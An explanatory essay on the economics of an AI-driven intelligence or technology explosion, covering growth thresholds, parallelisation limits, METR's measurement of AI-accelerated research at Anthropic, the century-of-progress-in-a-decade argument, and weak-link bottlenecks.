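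In a simplified version, λ is 1 and *f* is the share of the work that AI does in each part of the economy. The subscripts S, H, G and Y stand for software research, hardware research, general research and the production of output. Growth is explosive if

*f*_S/β_S + *f*_H/β_H + *f*_G/β_G + *f*_Y > 1

Suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1 per cent. If AI does half of hardware research, hardware research effort rises by about half a per cent. In the long run this improves hardware by half a per cent divided by β_H, and better hardware runs more AI. The software term works the same way. General research makes the economy more productive, which pays for more chips. Extra output pays for chips directly, so its term has no β. If the four effects together add more than another 1 per cent to the supply of AI labour, each rise leads to a larger one and growth speeds up.

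Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the whole economy. If the share *f* is the same in every part where AI works, the thresholds are as follows.

| Where AI does a share *f* of the work | Left side of the condition | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5*f* | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | *f* + 5*f* = 6*f* | 17% |
| All research and production | *f* + 5*f* + 0.32*f* + *f* = 7.32*f* | about 14% |

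The paper's own threshold for the last case is 13 per cent, slightly lower than this simplified sum gives. Fully automating software research alone gives exactly the threshold of 1, so only a little automation elsewhere is needed to exceed it. With 5 per cent automation in the other three areas, the total is about 1.3. Davidson and colleagues simulated such a case and found a singularity within six years.

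Crossing a threshold means only that the growth rate starts to rise, and just above it the rise can be extremely slow, so the thresholds can be this low even though computers already do a lot of the work in chip design. The thresholds also depend heavily on the β for hardware, which reflects an extraordinary period of rapid chip improvement. If chips came close to physical limits and β rose to 1, the threshold for hardware alone would be 100 per cent instead of 20, and the threshold for everything together would be about 30 per cent. The simplified sum also leaves out weak links, which are essential tasks that stay slow. According to Davidson and colleagues, these bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

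Forethought adds up the returns of different loops in a similar way. It puts the odds of acceleration at about 65 per cent for chip technology alone and 80 per cent for chip production alone, which requires robots. The odds are 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. These are rough judgements, but the order makes sense. The loops most likely to accelerate also depend on slow physical work, so the most probable explosion would be slower than some less probable ones.

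### How many researchers can usefully work at once

In Jones's equation, progress can reach any speed given enough researchers. If λ is 0.5, making progress a hundred times as fast takes ten thousand times as many researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. Twice as many workers with twice the materials can make twice as many chairs, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery.

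His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to develop those tools first.

Trammell therefore caps the research effort that counts in the model at the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. A company with a million AI researchers and tools that can coordinate only ten thousand of them gets the work of ten thousand. The software that OpenAI used to pass insights between groups of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is one such tool.

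AI research is hard to speed up partly because some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A company cannot avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. Researchers also need to avoid overlapping plans and to learn from one another's results.

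What happens next depends on how quickly the tools for working in parallel improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual condition for an explosion holds.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

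This weakens the case from historical returns. Returns below 1 still rule out an explosion in the software loop, but returns above 1 no longer guarantee one. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

The limit on how many researchers can usefully work together could be much higher for AIs than for people, because new copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and records. Even within that limit, AI researchers could become more intelligent. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

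### Doing more tasks and doing more work

The usual model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, taken literally, this means a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

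Tadepalli's model splits research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.

Research progress can explode only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 researchers. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks. That may be a better use of them, but the laboratory can never do more than the work of 1,100 researchers. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, its progress keeps slowing. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, progress also stalls, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the pace of research.

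To estimate the returns for efficiency, Tadepalli compares two growth rates. AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of these rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The estimate for capability is higher, at 3.45, but it depends on more assumptions. It is based on the growing length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do.

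Both ranges of uncertainty include values below 1. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are noisy and describe the past. The model also leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training new models. The more useful finding is that the speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten.

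### Measuring the speed-up at one AI company

AI companies have much better data on this than anyone else, and in late 2026 Anthropic let outsiders see some of it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff.

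METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured on a capability index that combines many benchmarks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

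Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the rise in the index because it requires an estimate of what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. Outsiders cannot check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

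An index could also rise at a steady rate even if AI were helping a good deal. In Jones's equation, research effort has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate constant. If AI supplied the extra effort, a company's progress would look steady, even though it would have slowed without AI.

METR's figures don't show whether the loop could sustain itself, since Anthropic could double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate what progress would need to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They estimate the returns to research at about 1, and find that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 0.065 points on a widely used index. One point of capability therefore takes about a 15 per cent improvement in algorithms, so each extra point would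 have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider Anthropic engineers' estimate that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit appeared to be close to zero. Spread evenly over those points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. But the benefit per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole benefit had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out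 a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Researchers have asked companies for better data, including the training compute of recent models, how much the companies spend on staff and on different uses of chips, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Training compute matters because outsiders usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that added computing power doesn't explain, and their estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain. If a model improves as much as it would have with twelve times the computing power, and outsiders think computing power grew fourfold, they credit algorithms with the remaining factor of three. If computing power only doubled, the correct factor is six.

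Even complete data might not settle whether growth has a vertical asymptote. Ord notes that the answer depends on the whole future path, so measurements over a short stretch cannot prove that an asymptote exists. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after is faster than exponential, but it would never reach a vertical asymptote if the pattern continued.

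An acceleration in AI research could also stay largely within AI research and similar fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at messier work. METR's estimate, too, mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Algorithms could therefore improve faster every month while drug trials still took years.

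## The argument that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade

Science might speed up enormously even if the software feedback loop stalls. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI research effort is growing so fast that progress would accelerate sharply once AI did as much research as people do. They call this a technology explosion, and their benchmark for it is a century of progress, at the rate of the past hundred years, in one decade. That decade would start soon after AI caught up with human researchers, whenever that happens. They think progress at least this fast is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow AI down.

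The argument has four premises:

1. AI research effort grows hundreds of times faster than human research effort.
2. AI research effort will reach parity with human research effort, probably within two decades.
3. AI can then substitute for human researchers, so extra AI effort has the same effect as extra scientists.
4. Returns to research fall slowly enough that the extra effort still buys much faster progress.

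The argument does not require a feedback loop, although one would help. It also does not require AI to become more intelligent than the best human scientists, because a large enough increase in the number of AI systems doing research would be enough.

### Why a century takes a 600-fold increase

The calculation uses the idea production function, with a λ of 0.75 to allow for duplicated work and a β of 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. A hundred times as many researchers then make progress about 32 times as fast. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, which gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4/2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. At that rate, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century. To improve as much in a decade, it has to grow ten times as fast.

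That takes two increases in research effort:

- Effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to make progress ten times as fast to begin with.
- Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. Over ten years that is a factor of 1.4^10, or about 29.

Multiplying the two gives about 620. But effort would rise gradually, so the early years would contribute little and the final level would have to be higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the necessary growth at around 100 per cent a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving the equation exactly gives about 120 per cent a year, or 2,700-fold.

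The difference hardly matters, because AI research effort rises ten million-fold over the decade even in the conservative scenario. That scenario assumes that AI reaches parity just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and that there is no software feedback loop. Algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, or about 10,000 times over the decade. The computing power available for running AI doubles each year, a rise of about 1,000-fold over the decade. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year. In the aggressive scenario, which includes a feedback loop, it grows 25-fold a year.

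The table shows how many years of ordinary progress would occur in ten years, according to the equation. For the conservative scenario, the paper's method gives slightly more than 300 years, while an exact solution gives 279.

| λ | Effort doubles every year | Effort grows fivefold every year | Effort grows 25-fold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 310 | 695 |
| 0.75 | 81 | 279 | 658 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 218 | 585 |
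| 0.25 | 24 | 86 | 368 |

The table has no column for β because β cancels out, as long as the past century had the steady growth that the equation describes. Steeper diminishing returns would slow the accelerated decade, but they would also have slowed the century it is measured against. MacAskill made the same point in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, saying that people's expectations of technology in 2125 already account for ideas getting harder to find. The fourth premise therefore requires only that ideas don't start getting harder to find more quickly than before.

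The argument is much more sensitive to λ, which might not stay constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. The conservative scenario assumes that the pattern of that period would hold through a ten-million-fold rise.

In a note, they try an equation in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. The idea is that as AI researchers multiply, they first do the work that is easy to divide up, and more of what remains requires waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. They set the equation so that a few extra researchers today would help as much as before. A ten million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" on this model. It is weaker still if effort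 rises gradually, because progress reaches that speed only at the end and the whole decade yields about 70 years of progress.

So two equations that give the same effect for hiring one more scientist give estimates of progress over the decade that differ by a factor of four. Nobody has data from anywhere near a ten-million-fold increase to choose between them.

### How fast AI effort is growing

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power used to train leading models, adjusted for better algorithms, was growing more than tenfold a year. They assumed that, as a result, the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability fell to a tenth each year. If the computing power available for running models also grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year.

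AI effort is growing by 2,400 per cent a year, 600 times the 4 per cent for human researchers. Comparing doubling rates gives a less dramatic ratio. AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort once every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as fast.

The assumption that better training makes models cheaper to run is less secure. According to another of the paper's notes, halving a model's running costs by making it smaller takes about four times as much effective training compute. At that rate, a tenfold gain in training allows only about 3.2 times as many AI workers. Effort in the conservative scenario would then rise 100,000-fold instead of ten million-fold, and the decade would bring about 175 years of progress.

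Judging by prices, running costs appear to have fallen faster than this. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Some of that decline comes from cheaper chips, which don't increase the number of AI workers each chip can run. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.35 gives 9.6, close to their tenfold figure.

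The rate of price decline varies widely around the average. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability. The slower rate is more relevant to a decade in which AI gets cheaper without getting smarter, though it is still above the 2.5-fold gain in the conservative scenario. The rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites declines of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

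Computing power has grown at least as fast as the paper assumed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds a larger increase for the kind of work that AI agents do, after accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. The first premise has therefore held up well since 2025, at least for tasks that benchmarks can measure.

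### When AI counts as equal to human researchers

The number of AI workers is no longer the main obstacle to parity. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of the most capable agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The world has about ten million researchers, so even on the lowest estimate, 7 per cent of this hardware could supply as many hours as all of them.

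But more hours of work add little progress if the agents cannot do the job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A month earlier, Epoch AI had said that AI could "not yet" automate AI research. The revised web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects AI to match the best human researchers later than the original did, in "the coming decade or two" rather than "the coming years".

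MacAskill and Moorhouse describe parity both as AI contributing as much as doubling the number of human researchers would, and as AI being able to do almost all the thinking that research requires. AI could meet the first description without meeting the second. Suppose AI does half of the work in every project, so people can finish twice as many. AI has then contributed as much as doubling the number of researchers would. But if AI effort grows fivefold the next year, nothing more gets done, because people are already fully occupied with their half. The argument depends on AI that can do almost all the thinking, which may arrive much later.

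Even then, a million copies of one model may not amount to a million researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in line with the number of AI workers, but acknowledge that this is debatable. When a profession expands, it may have to hire less able people, and one study they cite attributes about half of the apparent crowding effect to this. Copies don't get less able as their number grows, so λ could be closer to 1 for AI workers than for people. But their shared blind spots would make λ smaller.

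Companies could also use the extra computing power to run fewer but smarter models. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands. Four world-class players suggested the team's moves and the rest voted on them. The game shows how much one exceptional mind can contribute and how little tens of thousands of weaker ones can add. Growth in the number of AI researchers may greatly overstate the growth in useful effort if AI stays at the level of an ordinary researcher, but could understate it if AI becomes much better than the best researchers.

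### Experiments that thinking cannot hurry

Research takes equipment, physical work and time as well as thinking, but the argument so far has only accounted for the thinking. MacAskill's own example is research on how diet early in life affects lifespan. An ideal trial would take 70 years, even with a million AI nutritionists, because the participants would have to grow old. Particle physicists need accelerators that take many years to build, and new drugs need human trials.

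To allow for equipment and physical work, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort and everything physical a weight of 0.3. If thinking grows fivefold a year, total effort grows about threefold a year even if the physical part never grows, which still brings about 170 years of progress in the decade. If running costs also fall at the slower rate from the paper's note, the decade brings just over a century of progress.

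The paper's text overstates this margin. It estimates that AI effort would have to rise 10,000-fold to make up for the lack of equipment, and compares this with a conservative projection of a ten billion-fold rise. The paper's own table puts the projected rise at ten million-fold, which exceeds the requirement by a factor of a thousand, not a million. That margin is still large, but it depends entirely on an equation in which more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Taken literally, the equation implies that a laboratory with a single microscope could make any discovery in biology with enough AI effort.

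MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that the slowest fields do not set the overall pace. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, they argue, there could be a century's worth of development in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology. Whether they are right depends on how one adds up progress in different fields. MacAskill suggests weighting fields by importance, but he also doubts that knowing all of mathematics would change the world as much as the atomic bomb did. The hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 illustrate the problem, since one field can have an extraordinary year while most technology changes little.

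The equation measures productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment, so it doesn't require judgements of importance. But a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, which reduces its weight in the average. Agriculture employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1 per cent of the country's output. If half of all spending goes to industries where progress becomes 20 times as fast, and the rest see no change, average progress is 10.5 times as fast. If the fast industries' products then become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of spending, the average falls to 2.9. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this problem in a note, but their reply defends the headline claim in a way that makes it less informative, because a decade could count as a century of progress even if cancer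 treatment barely improved.

A better reply is that AI could learn far more from each experiment. If laboratory time were scarce and thinking abundant, it would make sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best experiments and analysing the results. This would help a great deal where experiments are now badly chosen, but only up to a point. Suppose a problem now takes 20 six-month experiments, one after another. If perfect planning reduced that to four, the answer would arrive in two years instead of ten. More thought would not shorten those two years unless someone found a quicker kind of experiment.

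Laboratories could also run more experiments at once, first by moving people into experimental work and later by using robots. They could then answer more questions in the same time, but they wouldn't answer a given question sooner if each test depends on the last.

The remaining reply is that simulations and old data can replace some experiments. AlphaFold is the best example. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories working at their current rate would have needed 80 years to determine as many protein structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had already measured, and it does not predict everything about a protein that matters for drugs. A simulation of something nobody has measured well, such as how a new drug affects an ageing brain, would need new measurements before anyone could trust it.

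The replies make a strong case that science would speed up despite the need for physical experiments, but a much weaker case that every important field would move ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by the end of the decade, though it also predicts strong incentives to remove the obstacles.

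Some of those obstacles are rules. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after its final trial results were announced, possibly in part because they had to give at least 15 days' notice. Countries might also choose to go slowly. MacAskill considers this the strongest reason to expect a delay, and notes that the world has shown such restraint before without a world government. Scientists have been able to clone people for some time but have not done so, and China imprisoned the researcher He Jiankui after he produced gene-edited twins. MacAskill doubts that such restraint would last, because the rewards for abandoning it would keep growing.

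### A compressed century in biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a narrower forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that once powerful AI existed, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, the forecast includes preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

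Amodei's forecast covers less ground than MacAskill and Moorhouse's, but it is bolder about medicine. He expects medicine to progress about ten times as fast, whereas their forecast doesn't depend on any medical progress.

He reaches this conclusion by asking what would limit an AI that was already very intelligent. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments on them take time. Some of the necessary data does not exist. Some systems are too complex to predict, people and their laws can block progress, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He thinks that beyond a certain point these factors matter more than additional intelligence. He is open to the possibility of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

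His case for a large speed-up despite these limits rests partly on the fact that a small number of biologists, often the same people repeatedly, have made many of the most important advances. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, which is a good reason to think that more people of the same ability would discover more. It does not show how much more, since some of them would make the same discoveries.

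Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because so many drugs barely work, and statistics partly support him. If a drug has twice the effect, a trial needs only about a quarter as many participants to detect it with the same confidence. But a smaller trial is not always shorter. A drug meant to prevent dementia ten years later takes ten years to test, unless researchers can find an early sign that reliably predicts who will get the disease. Finding such signs may be one of the most valuable things AI could do for medicine, but confirming that they are reliable also takes years of following patients.

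Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated the forecast in September, after Claude discovered a molecular machine that may provide a new way to edit genes. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that in November he promised the end of cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, in a video for prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares. The video is a poor source for a medical forecast because it was a sales pitch. The gene-editing discovery is better evidence, but it shows only that AI can help find new mechanisms in biology. Someone still has to turn this one into a treatment and test it on patients.

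## Whether the slowest tasks hold back the whole

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields do not set the overall pace, but this holds only if rapid progress in one field can make up for slow progress in another. Economists who study weak links doubt that it can. A weak link is an essential task whose slow progress limits the output of the whole, however fast the other tasks improve. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, whose rubber seals, or O-rings, became brittle in the cold and leaked. The accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of economic development.

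### Tasks that cannot replace each other

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as a combination of many tasks. In its simplest form, their equation is

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y* is total output, and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task's price rises 1 per cent relative to the others, firms use σ per cent less of it relative to the others. The elasticity is very high between two brands of petrol and close to zero between engines and car bodies. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes the tasks complements, so every task is essential and no amount of one can fully replace another.

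The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 1/2, because the equation becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … Suppose developing drugs consists only of designing molecules and testing them, with 10 units of each. Output is then 5. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises to 9.1. Unlimited design raises it only to 10, the amount of testing. With any number of tasks, if all but one are unlimited, output equals the amount of the remaining one.

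Removing most of the weak links still raises output. With twenty equal tasks and a σ of 0.3, making 17 of them unlimited multiplies output by about 2.3, and making 19 unlimited multiplies it by 3.6. Output has no ceiling only if all twenty are unlimited.

For a real economy, Jones and Tonetti need only the share *s* of total output spent on the tasks that become unlimited. When those tasks become unlimited, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

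| What becomes unlimited | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All work done at a computer (a third of output) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Infinite software would make the American economy about 2 per cent richer if σ is 0.5, and less if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Jones published a version of the argument in summer 2026 in which, according to Conversable Economist, cognitive work makes up half of all inputs but the gain is only 19 per cent. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

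The results depend heavily on σ, so the evidence for its value matters. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on σ, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks machines do. They also note that the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even as computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, that share should have risen. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) offers the explanation that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide "what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test".

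The figures in the table nevertheless understate what AI could do. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks constant, as if the programmers AI replaces did no other work. If the freed third of the economy's resources could do the remaining work equally well, the gain would be 78 per cent instead of 19 per cent. Programmers can't readily do the work of electricians, for example, so the true gain is probably between these two figures.

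People can switch between tasks more easily in research, which greatly reduces how much the slowest tasks hold back the whole. In Tadepalli's model, people move to whatever the machines cannot do. If there are *L* people and machines do a share α of the tasks without limit, research capacity is *L*/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)). With a σ of 0.3, a laboratory of 100 people whose machines do 90 per cent of the tasks can do the work of about 2,700 researchers. At 99 per cent, it can do the work of 72,000. That is a 720-fold increase, more than the roughly 600-fold increase needed for a century of progress in a decade. A technology explosion is therefore possible even if machines cannot do some of the thinking tasks, provided few enough of those tasks remain. However, the formula assumes unlimited AI and leaves out the wait for physical experiments.

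### Seventy years of American automation

Jones and Tonetti also measured how much weak links have mattered in the past. They used growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its causes, to explain productivity growth in American private business as a whole and in five industries. The paper is preliminary, and the figures here come from Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, unless otherwise stated.

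Government statistics do not record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share for private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

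Jones and Tonetti also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Under that assumption, people barely got better at any given task, while machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Machines and other capital earned about 35 per cent of income, so this lead was worth 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points of growth a year. Productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so the machines' lead accounts for essentially all of that growth.

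They then imagined that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. In that case, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the economy's costs, and improving them further would have made little difference. The loss is smaller for individual industries, at 28 per cent in agriculture since 1950 and between 20 per cent (computers) and 57 per cent (motor vehicles) since 1987.

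The 87 per cent figure is uncertain. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at "essentially all" of productivity growth. The figure falls to 57 per cent with a σ of 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent with a σ of 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. The history of automation, which comes from ChatGPT, is a bigger worry. If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case.

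If the finding is even roughly right, it undermines the example of infinite software, because most of the growth since 1950 came from giving machines new tasks and the software calculation includes no new tasks. Jones and Tonetti call such calculations warm-up exercises, and the 2 per cent should not be read as a forecast.

### A slow future and a fast one

The forecasts come from a model in which the economy pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In the slow scenario, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

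In the slow future, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than without any acceleration. In the fast future, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, incomes then become infinite before 2060, which means the model breaks down. In slides from May 2026, Jones has growth in the fast future reaching 13 per cent instead, and the slow future barely changes.

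What happens after that depends on the last few tasks:

- If people must always do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. Income per person then takes about 140 years to double.
- If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, even in the slow future.
- If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the slow future heads very gradually towards growth of 19 per cent a year.

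The 19 per cent comes from the formula Φ*n*/(1−Φ), where *n* is population growth of 1 per cent and Φ is the strength of the feedback between ideas and output. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for the slow future. A value of 0.90 would give 9 per cent a year, and a value of 1 would give an explosion, so small errors in Φ greatly change the outcome. In the slow future, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Studying weak links may therefore help a good deal in forecasting this century, but very little in forecasting the long-run trajectory.

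*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that the last tasks take a long time to automate. Even when machines eventually take over every task, the share that people do shrinks as a power of time. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to time, it takes ten times as long to reach 1 per cent as to reach 10 per cent, and ten times as long again to reach 0.1 per cent. Growth in the model can still become explosive, although wages stagnate in the long run.

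Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because damaging one link can be enough to break the chain. For example, someone using AI to hack the financial system would not need to automate the rest of the economy first.

### Whether the bottlenecks would stay put

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the study as an account of past growth but doubts that it will change many optimists' minds. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but in reality companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever tasks were holding them back. Jones's own slides support this, since he notes in them that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns.

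But high returns do not guarantee quick success. Jones gives the example of driverless cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA contest, despite the obvious rewards. The remaining tasks also tend to be the hardest to automate. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Aiming research at bottlenecks would surely help, but it is hard to say whether it would save five years or fifty.

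Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Human labour grows slowly, but companies could buy more digital workers every year, just as they buy machines. This would remove the main drag on growth if digital workers could do the bottleneck tasks. Otherwise, adding more of them would only increase the output of tasks that are already plentiful. The machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already multiply in this way, so Coey's reply is a claim about what AI will soon be able to do.

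Coey's strongest point is that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Davidson and colleagues' model does separate them, and it shows growth exploding despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree that speed matters, because growth also explodes in their fast scenario. The two groups mainly disagree about how fast automation will be, and data that end in 2023 cannot settle that.

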